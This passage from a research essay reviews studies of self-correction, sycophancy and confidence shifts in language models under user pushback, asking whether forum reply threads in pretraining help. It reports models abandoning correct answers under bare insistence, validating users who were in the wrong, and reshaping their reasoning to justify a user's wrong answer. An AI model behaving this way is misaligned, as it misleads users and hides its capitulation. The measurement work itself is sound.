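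For some models, the researchers inserted mistakes of exactly this type into the training solutions. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability p, the solution named a quantity that was not yet ready, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Another mistake could follow the first with the same probability, so the average number of false starts per step was

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

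At p = 20%, this is one false start for every four steps, and at 50% it is one for every step.

The next table shows how the models did. The middle column averages all the tests, and the last column covers problems that needed 23 operations. The training problems needed at most 15.

| Error rate in pretraining (p) | Average accuracy | Accuracy on 23-operation problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | 78.3% |
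| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

Every model trained on the same number of tokens. The false starts use up some of those tokens, so the models with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems and still did better.

The models also didn't learn to insert errors into their own solutions. With p at 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At each point in the data, the correct step was still more likely than any particular error, so a model that picks likely continuations mostly writes correct steps. Leaving the errors out of the loss, as a developer might do with insults in a thread, made almost no difference. The average at p = 50% was 97.7% with this masking and 97.5% without it.

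Ye and colleagues found that detecting a mistake was much easier than fixing it. The internal activity of a model trained only on error-free solutions contained information about its mistakes, and a small add-on could judge with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be computed. But when they used this detector to make the model go back and try again, accuracy on one set of 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Pretraining on corrections raised it to 95%.

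They then checked whether a developer could add the corrections later. They took the model pretrained on error-free solutions and tuned it on data with p at 20%.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA on corrections | 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on settings |
| Error-free pretraining, then full tuning on corrections | 96.9% |
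| Pretraining on corrections | 96.2% |

LoRA did not match pretraining on corrections, and with some settings it made the model worse. Full tuning, which adjusts every weight, matched it but used as many tokens as the original pretraining. For the same total number of tokens, full tuning was no better than pretraining on corrections from the start.

*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models that predict the amino acid sequence of a short protein from laboratory measurements. The researchers inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by a special token and the right one. Models pretrained this way learned to correct themselves, but fine-tuning alone did not teach the skill.

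Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced the blind spot using LoRA on only 5,306 examples. The results probably differ because of the models' pretraining data. Ye and colleagues' error-free model was pretrained on data with no corrections, whereas Llama was pretrained on a large corpus of ordinary text. Light tuning may bring out a skill only if pretraining has already taught it. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also measured different things. If it is right, the effect of filtering out reply threads depends on whether the remaining corpus still contains enough corrections to teach the skill.

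### Reflection during ordinary pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) shows that models learn at least some self-correction from ordinary text. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints, which are saved copies of OLMo 2 models from different points in pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a question and flawed reasoning, usually followed by "Wait,", and let it continue. In one set-up a stronger model had planted the error, and in the other the flawed reasoning was the checkpoint's own.

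A model with 7 billion parameters showed signs of reflection after training on 198 billion of an eventual 4 trillion tokens. On a problem with planted errors, it wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" Accuracy on planted errors rose with pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Even without "Wait," the models recovered from more of these errors as pretraining went on.

Checkpoints recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, but from at least one of their own errors in only 154. This test is very lenient, since a single recovery was enough to count. The comparison also doesn't measure Tsui's blind spot, because the two groups contained different errors. The second group included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, so these were unusually hard. With further pretraining, checkpoints explicitly remarked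 on mistakes more often in both groups, but the link between pretraining and successful self-correction was weaker and varied by task.

Base models also rarely reflect without being prompted to. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a base model's answers to a set of maths problems, a far lower rate than in models tuned for reasoning.

The Essential AI researchers were surprised that models could learn explicit self-reflection from ordinary web data, and they leave open which data are responsible. Candidates include forum arguments, maths tutorials that work through a common mistake, fiction, and transcripts of speech, in which people correct themselves all the time. OLMo 2 is fully open, so someone could remove one of these sources, repeat part of the pretraining and see whether reflection appears later or less often.

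### From maths problems to forum threads

In Ye and colleagues' data, each error is immediately followed by a correction from the same author, whereas in a reply thread the correction usually comes from someone else. The table compares three exchanges with the tests above. The third exchange is an invented addition to the pasta thread.

| Exchange | Whose error | Who finds it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
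| Ravi tells Dana that the claim is wrong | Dana's | Ravi | Error in the user's message |
| Dana concedes after Mei's explanation | Dana's | Mei | Revision with outside help |
| Dana adds "Edit: I had this backwards" before anyone replies | Dana's | Dana | Error in the model's own answer |

Rebuttals like Ravi's are the most common of the three, and they resemble correcting other people's errors, which models already do well. The models in Tsui's test fixed 88.1% of the errors in users' school maths problems. Adding more rebuttals to a corpus may therefore do little to help models correct their own text, which they do less well. Concessions are closer to self-correction, but they are rare and normally follow someone else's objection, so they are poor examples of finding a mistake alone.

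Authors' edits to their own writing are the best match for self-correction. Ye and colleagues suspect that web articles contain few of them, because a writer who notices an error deletes it. Forums may preserve more, since quietly changing a post makes the replies beneath it look absurd, and some authors leave the mistake and add a note. Developers collecting these edits should check that the original error is still there, because a note like "Edit: fixed the temperature" teaches a model little if the wrong temperature is gone.

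Rebuttals could plausibly help anyway. A base model has no fixed speaker of its own and learns to continue every voice in a thread. From many rebuttals it might learn a general sequence of a claim, a signal such as "wait" or "no", and a better claim, which it could apply to text from any source. One OLMo 2 checkpoint continued a flawed answer with "Wait, what? I thought it was Louisiana?", which could plausibly appear on a forum. On this view, threads help teach the skill, and later training determines whether an assistant uses it on its own answers.

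A fairly simple test could check this in base models. A researcher would write a dialogue between two named people, plant an error in one person's message, and have the model continue as either person. If threads teach a general habit of correction, a model trained with them should correct the error more often in both cases than a model trained without them. If threads only teach a model to correct someone else's errors, the gain should appear mainly when it continues as the other person.

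The size of any effect is even less certain. Ye and colleagues compared a corpus with no corrections at all to corpora full of them. Filtering out reply threads removes only some corrections, because other text contains them too. Neither they nor Tsui removed forum replies from training data, so their results cannot show how much self-correction a model would lose.

Corrections in a forum are also less reliable, because people sometimes take back things that were right. In a further experiment by Ye and colleagues, the solutions contained "fake" mistakes. Each was a step picked at random from later in the solution and then retracted, even though some of these steps would have been fine. A moderate number still helped, with an average accuracy of 95.1% at p = 20%, compared with 91.8% for the error-free model. At p = 50%, accuracy dropped to 74.6%, although genuine mistakes at the same rate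 had produced the best result of all. These results are a reason to check how often forum users retract correct statements before adding many concessions to a corpus.

Anyone who runs the comparison should report accuracy on internal and external errors separately. If a model trained with threads fixes 88% of users' errors and 18% of its own, and a model trained without them fixes 60% and 18%, the blind spot is 0.80 for the first and 0.70 for the second. The model without threads looks better by that measure, although it corrects itself no more often and is much worse at correcting users.

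## Testing sycophancy and willingness to disagree

In the pasta thread, Mei had the right answer and Dana kept insisting on the wrong one. Tests of sycophancy put a model in Mei's position and check whether it gives in. Better tests also put the model in Dana's position, where it should give in.

### Four kinds of test

In the most common test, a model answers a factual question and a user then objects. If the first answer was right, the user proposes a wrong one, and the regressive rate is the share of these cases in which the model switches to it. If the first answer was wrong, the user proposes the right one, and the progressive rate is the share in which the model switches.

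Yang and colleagues ran this test on 500 maths and 500 medical questions. A language model wrote four objections to each answer: a plain contradiction, the same contradiction from a self-described expert, an explanation, and a citation of an invented article. Each objection appeared once after the model's answer and once before the question in a new conversation. The resulting rate therefore combines cases where the model abandoned an answer it had already given with cases where it deferred to an objection it saw before answering.

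Opinion-matching tests have no correct answers to score against. The user gives a short biography, states a view and asks which of two options the model supports. For example, a researcher who thinks work on interpreting AI models is important asks whether most of that work is on the wrong track. Researchers treat 50% agreement as neutral, since a model unaffected by the biography should agree with the user about half the time.

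Other tests measure how models advise someone who is in the wrong. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Readers blamed the poster in every one of these cases. A second model judges whether the tested model's reply comforts the poster ("validation"), avoids clear guidance ("indirectness") or accepts the poster's version of events ("framing"). A kind reply that also tells the poster they were wrong can still count as validation, so a high validation score doesn't always mean the model avoided disagreeing.

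The last kind of test counts how many turns a model keeps its position under pressure. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) built SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of five-turn conversations. "Turn of Flip" is the average number of turns before the model leaves the position it should hold, and "Number of Flip" is how often it changes sides. In the debate part, the model is assigned a position, and the user repeats "I do not agree with your argument" four times without giving a reason. A small version of the open model Qwen2.5 kept its position for 0.83 turns and changed sides 2.63 times, while the largest version kept its position for 4.90 turns and almost never changed sides.

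SYCON-Bench also tests whether a model disagrees before anyone presses it. Its questions contain a false premise that a good answer has to correct, as in "Why does pasta cook faster in the mountains?" When a model failed to do so, Hong and colleagues asked it directly whether the premise was true. Depending on the model, it correctly said no in 51% to 75% of these cases. As with self-correction, many of the failures occurred even though the model had the necessary knowledge.

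### Why regressive change is not enough

Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A user then objects to every answer, proposing a wrong answer where the model was right and the right answer where it was wrong.

| Model | Regressive rate | Progressive rate | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Weighs each objection | 10% | 70% | 82 |
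| Gives in to almost everyone | 90% | 90% | 42 |

The first model has the best regressive rate, although it learned nothing from 40 good corrections. A developer who looked only at that rate would choose it over the second model. A model that learned from threads mainly to defend itself could produce results like those in the first row.

Subtracting the regressive rate from the progressive rate avoids this problem. The difference is 0 for a model that never changes its answer and for one that always does, so only a model that can tell good objections from bad ones gets a high score.

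Some benchmarks count good changes as failures. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes changes to a right answer as well as changes to a wrong one. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) reran 400 questions under SycEval's rules, which flagged 40 exchanges as sycophantic. Their own judge, a language model that reads the whole conversation, judged 20 of those not sycophantic. The researchers checked the 20 by hand and found that the model had accepted a valid correction in nine, while in the other eleven it had kept its correct answer and the grader had misread the reply. They also applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user supplied good new evidence, and it recorded a change of side in 25.

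The choice of grader matters too. With GPT-4o as the grader, the same 400 exchanges produced 93 flags instead of 40.

### The same counterargument in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether a model judges an argument differently when a user presents it as an objection. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered the questions with written reasoning. Where two models disagreed, one answer served as the original and the other as the challenge. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenge was right.

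In the follow-up condition, the user replied to the model's answer with the challenge and asked for a final choice. In the side-by-side condition, the same model saw the question and both answers in one message and had to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model chose the challenge.

| Model | Original right: follow-up | Original right: side by side | Original wrong: follow-up | Original wrong: side by side |
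|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

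Seven of the eight models accepted the challenge more often as a follow-up than when it was shown alongside the original answer, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini accepted it less often as a follow-up. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave up a right answer 80% of the time when a user challenged it but chose the wrong argument 43% of the time when shown both together.

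Most models also accepted more good corrections as follow-ups, so the gap is not simply a loss of judgement. GPT-4.1 changed its answer more often when a user objected, but it was about equally good at distinguishing right objections from wrong ones. Its progressive rate exceeded its regressive rate by 25.5 points in the follow-up condition and 26.3 points side by side. Averaged over all eight models, the difference is 21.1 points for follow-ups and 24.6 side by side. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout account for all of the side-by-side advantage. The other six models average 22.6 points for follow-ups and 22.5 side by side.

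The experiment therefore shows that most of these models weigh arguments about equally well in both settings but are easier to persuade when a user objects. The setting may not be the only cause, since a request to reconsider can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

### What makes an objection persuasive

Kim and Khashabi also varied the wording of the follow-up. The next table averages the eight models, with differences calculated before rounding.

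| Objection | Accepted when the original was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| About half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Answer only, in formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| A short remark on where the two arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
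| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

More reasoning made an objection more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. In a sample of 319 exchanges, a separate model scored the objection and the original argument, each out of 25. On average, the objection scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when the tested model gave in, and 2.6 points lower when it held firm.

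Wording could matter more than reasons. The formal answer-only objection and "The answer should be C" both give an answer without support, yet models accepted the first 24% of the time overall and the second 85%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual assertiveness, though "Are you sure?" is just as casual and models accepted it far less often. Models may instead have read "The answer should be C" as an instruction, or as information from someone who has the answer key.

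The models seldom apologised when they switched to the user's answer. They altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit it, so a search for phrases like "you're right" would miss many of these cases.

Reasoning before answering usually makes models less sycophantic. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a suggested answer to each question, attributed either to the user or to "a Stanford professor". On the factual questions, the suggestion was always wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B's answer without a suggestion was right, it switched to the user's suggestion 38% of the time if it answered directly and 8% if it reasoned first. For the professor's suggestion, the rates were 84% and 21%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate for the user's suggestion from 8% to 17%.

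Reasoning can also hide sycophancy. In some cases where a model gave in, Feng and colleagues found calculation errors, contradictions or one-sided arguments that made the user's option look justified.

All of these experiments used finished assistants from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show which training stage made the models easier to persuade.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues looked for that stage by testing copies of three open model families saved at each point in training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The table's figures are percentages, and a higher number means more sycophancy.

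| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressive change | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion matching | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
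| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference tuning, every score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. The largest late increase came after that stage, when Olmo 3's opinion matching rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

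After instruction tuning, opinion matching and social sycophancy rose, while regressive change fell. The fall came entirely from the maths questions. The next table splits the pushback test by subject and adds the progressive rate.

| Model | Questions | Regressive: base → instruction-tuned | Progressive: base → instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Maths | 65.6% → 37.0% | 83.7% → 47.9% |
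| | Medicine | 66.1% → 86.0% | 66.2% → 85.5% |
| Olmo 3 | Maths | 76.8% → 46.9% | 72.2% → 38.1% |
| | Medicine | 84.1% → 86.7% | 62.6% → 85.3% |
| Tülu 3 | Maths | 54.6% → 27.6% | 66.9% → 43.3% |
| | Medicine | 61.2% → 79.6% | 61.0% → 84.7% |

The two rates rise or fall together in every row. Instruction tuning made the models harder to persuade about maths and easier to persuade about medicine, whether or not the user was right. After tuning, SmolLM3 accepted false medical corrections about as often as true ones. One reason could be that a model can redo a sum but can't check a medical fact by calculation. The test is also deliberately hard, because the objections use invented support for both right and wrong answers. By Shapira and colleagues' standard of warrant, a model that can't look up a citation may even have good reason to accept it.

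The base models' rates are less trustworthy than the others. A base model has no chat format, so the researchers gave it a transcript with the question, its answer and the user's objection, followed by the words "Revised Answer:". That label strongly implies that the answer should change. The later models were given an ordinary conversation without the label, so part of the drop after instruction tuning may come from the prompt. Replacing the objection with a neutral remark, as in Huang and Cai's measure of capitulation, would show how much.

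The social scores have a different weakness. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, so the researchers kept only 15% to 48% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, 14% to 20% of the coherent base replies comforted the poster, which is closer to the 7% for a set of human replies than to the 59% to 74% for instruction-tuned models. However, the base models accepted the poster's version of events about 90% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

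### Scoring the training data

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues looked inside the models. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded a model's internal activity at the answer that agreed with the user and at the one that disagreed. The average difference gave them a direction, v, which they treated as the model's representation of sycophancy. They then ran samples of training data through the model and scored each example x:

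score(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

Here a(x) is the average internal activity over the example, and μ is the average over all the sampled training data. An average example scores zero, and a positive score means the activity leans towards sycophancy.

They also scored Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset in which each item is a Reddit post with two replies, one of which Reddit users preferred.

| Data | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
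|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Instruction tuning | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference tuning | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Reddit replies that users preferred | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |
| The other Reddit replies | −0.120 | −0.165 | −0.149 |

The pretraining figure for Tülu 3 comes from similar web text, because Meta has not released Llama's corpus.

Instruction data and preference data score about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. Pretraining text scores lower, and Reddit replies score lowest. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that replies are an unlikely source of sycophancy.

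There are good reasons to be cautious about the sycophancy scores. Adding the sycophancy direction to a model's activity while it wrote made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but hardly affected Olmo 3. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset contains no flattery, only maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer who weighs his cattle to check a news report. The score seems to respond partly to cheerful words, named characters and the style of an assistant, so pretraining text and Reddit replies may score low mainly because they don't sound like an assistant.

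Comparing the two replies to the same post avoids most of this problem. The reply users preferred scored higher in only 52% to 53% of pairs, so upvotes hardly select for this trait. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who filters replies by votes. But the dataset doesn't show what happens further down a thread, where people defend themselves or concede.

### Which stage is to blame

Yang and colleagues' benchmark results are evidence against a strong version of the view that preference tuning causes sycophancy. Their data still show some push toward sycophancy, because in all three families the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones.

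Human preferences may also have entered earlier. The researchers acknowledge that much of the instruction data came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning. A small model could therefore pick up sycophancy during instruction tuning that originated in people's ratings of another model. Pulipaka and colleagues cite work in which preference tuning on neutral data still passed on sycophancy.

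Other studies dispute the claim that base models are already sycophantic. Hong and colleagues measured how often models that had argued an assigned position in SYCON-Bench's debates kept it after one objection. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 94% of the time and the tuned version 45%. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 71% and 15%. The base version kept its position more often in five of the six pairs, though the differences were small for some larger models. The exception was the largest Qwen2.5 model, which went from 89% to 100% with tuning. On questions with a false premise, neither kind of model was consistently better.

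Base models may have appeared to hold firm because they were repeating themselves, whether or not they had processed the objection. Hong and colleagues report that these models tended to repeat the same text from the second turn onwards, which is why the researchers measured only the first objection. The tuned versions had usually been through preference tuning as well, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the later training stages.

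In *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist gave OpenAI's base models an opinion-matching test. Davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, both close to neutral. With "I believe the best answer is" added before the answer, as a reader had suggested, the rates were 56.7% and 52.6%.

| Test | What the user does | Prompt for the base model | Base models | Tuned models |
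|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, pushback | Proposes a wrong answer, sometimes with invented support | Transcript ending in "Revised Answer:" | Give in 59–78% of the time | 51–61% after instruction tuning |
| Hong and colleagues, debate | Says only that they disagree | Several example dialogues | Drop their position 0–29% of the time | 0–85% |
| Yang and colleagues, opinions | States a view, then asks | Plain question and answer | Agree 71–72% of the time | 80–92% after instruction tuning |
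| nostalgebraist, opinions | States a view, then asks | Choice of a lettered option | Agree 53–57% of the time | – |

The first two rows are compatible, because an objection with a specific answer and apparent evidence gives a model much more reason to change its answer than bare disagreement does. The last two are harder to reconcile, since both use the same kind of question. The answer format probably doesn't explain the difference. When Yang and colleagues measured the probability of each lettered option directly, their base models still gave the agreeable option 68% to 80%.

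That leaves the models' training data as a likely cause. Olmo 3's "base" model had already seen instruction data in midtraining. Davinci dates from 2020, before the web contained many chatbot answers. The sycophancy in newer base models may therefore come partly from assistant-style text in their corpora rather than from conversations between people. Researchers could test this by giving older and newer base models the same prompts and checking their corpora for such text.

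### How current models do

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models that were current in September 2026. In their benchmark, another model plays a user who reacts to each reply and keeps pressing over five messages. A judge scores sycophancy separately from coldness, which means failing to acknowledge what the user has shared or to respect their choices.

With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), sycophancy failures occurred in 26.2% of conversations for Grok 4.6, 27.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok the lowest and Gemini the highest of the models tested. The models most often failed by giving in when the user insisted without new evidence. Since 94% of the failures appeared after the first reply, a test of only the first reply would miss nearly all of them.

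These rates overstate how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers wrote each scenario twice and kept the version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, if there was one. The rates are better suited to comparing models, except for DeepSeek, which this selection puts at a disadvantage.

A prompt with an instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy failures to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made most models colder, and Gemini's coldness failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another prompt, which added an instruction to be proportionately warm, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 24.9% for Gemini without making either model colder, though the researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules.

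The models never failed the rule about updating on good evidence, under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. Their problem in this test was that they gave in too easily.

### What this means for reply threads

The results support part of the case for keeping threads, by suggesting that training before the preference stage does much to shape how a model handles disagreement. They don't show which part of the pretraining corpus matters, because Yang and colleagues compared stages of the same model and didn't test the effect of changing only the corpus. Their base models' regressive rates differ by up to 19 points, but those models also differ in size, developer and nearly all their training data.

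Even if filtering out reply threads has a real effect, it could be hard to see in a finished assistant. Instruction tuning changed social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points, and a few sentences in a system prompt changed it by 57 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash. If losing replies shifts a base model by three points, later training could easily hide the difference, though it could also amplify it.

Training on threads might affect a model's ability to judge an argument or its readiness to yield to one. When a model reads a thread in pretraining, it sees both sides as an outsider, much as in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition. As an assistant, it is one of the two people arguing. Hong and colleagues found that an outside view can make a large difference. The smallest Qwen2.5 model held its position for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83 when it was told to reason as a person called Andrew. If a model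 trained without threads did worse both in the side-by-side condition and when the user objected, it would probably have lost some ability to weigh arguments. If it did worse only when the user objected, filtering out the threads would have affected how it behaves under pressure.

If keeping reply threads in the training data makes a model firmer, it would help with sycophancy, the main weakness of current assistants. But the maths results show that a firmer model can also reject more good corrections, so a comparison has to report both how often each model gives in to wrong objections and how often it rejects correct ones.

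## Testing whether confidence moves correctly under pushback

Counting only changed answers misses changes in confidence. A model in Mei's place could keep its answer while its confidence drops from 95% to 55% or stays at 95%. Which response is better depends on how strong the objection is, so a test needs both a measure of calibration and a standard for how far confidence should move.

### How to measure calibration

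Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its size:

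ECE = (50 × 10 + 100 × 10 + 50 × 15) / 200 = 11.25 points

Keeping the signs gives +6.25 points. The model is overconfident on the whole, but the signed average hides its underconfidence at 60%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. This model is right 72.5% of the time, so it could get an ECE of zero by assigning every answer 72.5% confidence, which wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is useful here because it averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Assigning 72.5% to every answer would score 0.20, while assigning 100% to right answers and 0% to wrong ones would score a perfect 0.

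The result also depends on whether researchers measure confidence by reading the probability of the answer's token or by asking the model for a percentage or a phrase. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is right, while stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models struggle to use different phrases for different levels of internal confidence, and that the level a phrase corresponds to varies by task.

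Leaving out such phrases doesn't solve the problem, because people read a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants relied on an AI's answer about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with just "The answer is".

### An objection as evidence

Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and its users object to 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. This is what happens over 100 such answers:

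| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User objects | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| User does not object | 64 | 8 | 89% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single answer:

P(right | objection) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 0.57

The model's confidence should fall, but it should keep its answer, which is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the user doesn't object, its confidence should rise to 89%.

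If the model switched after every objection, it would lose 16 right answers and gain at most 12. Ignoring objections is also a mistake, because its confidence would stay at 80% on answers that are right only 57% of the time. An ordinary calibration test would miss this overconfidence, since confidence and accuracy are both 80% over all 100 answers and the ECE is therefore zero. To detect it, the tester has to measure calibration separately on the answers that users challenged.

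How far confidence should fall depends on the ratio of the rate at which users object to wrong answers to the rate at which they object to right ones. Here the ratio is three, so an objection divides the odds of being right by three, from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3. With a choice of two answers, a model that started below 75% should switch. The ratio should be higher for a sourced rebuttal like Ravi's. For someone who objects to everything, the ratio is one, so the mere fact of an objection should not change the model's confidence. This complicates tests in which the user objects to every answer, because only the content of the objections can carry information, but the model has no way to detect that the user always objects.

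### Too sure at first, too unsure when challenged

Researchers need to know how reliable an objector is to say how far a model's confidence should have moved. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave the model this information. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then showed it advice attributed to a second model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

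The researchers measured confidence using token probabilities rescaled to match accuracy, and compared it with the confidence given by Bayes' rule. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayes' rule value.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

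Gemma became much more confident when it could see its own answer, although the answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37%, and the model would change its answer.

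The +9 in the bottom right looks fairly good only because two large errors partly cancel. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the first answer, disagreement still moved confidence twice as far as it should have. If training on threads corrected only this overreaction to disagreement, the model would look more overconfident than one trained without threads in an ordinary conversation, where its earlier answer is visible.

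Gemma also switched answers too readily when its first answer was hidden. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is only guessing, but Gemma still switched its answer to the adviser's unless Gemma's confidence in its own answer was fairly high.

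The boost from a visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. Authorship made almost no difference in Ni's experiment, but there the model saw a full worked answer, and Gemma saw only a letter. Perhaps a model can be persuaded by an argument regardless of who wrote it, but is influenced by a letter alone only when the letter is presented as its own choice.

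GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models too deferential, but they tested no base models, so their results can't show which training stage causes the overreaction.

### Separating the user from the opinion

In most conversations, nobody tells the model how accurate the objector is. The user's opinion is still weak evidence, so some movement towards it is reasonable. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this from sycophancy by asking the model for the same probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to a named person, and with the same opinion introduced by "I believe". The extra movement in the third version is due to the user being the source. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable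 in a particular culture.

The table shows changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a model at 60% confidence, an increase of 0.62 raises confidence to 74%, and an increase of 0.07 raises it to 62%.

| Model | A named person believes it | Extra shift when the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
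| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
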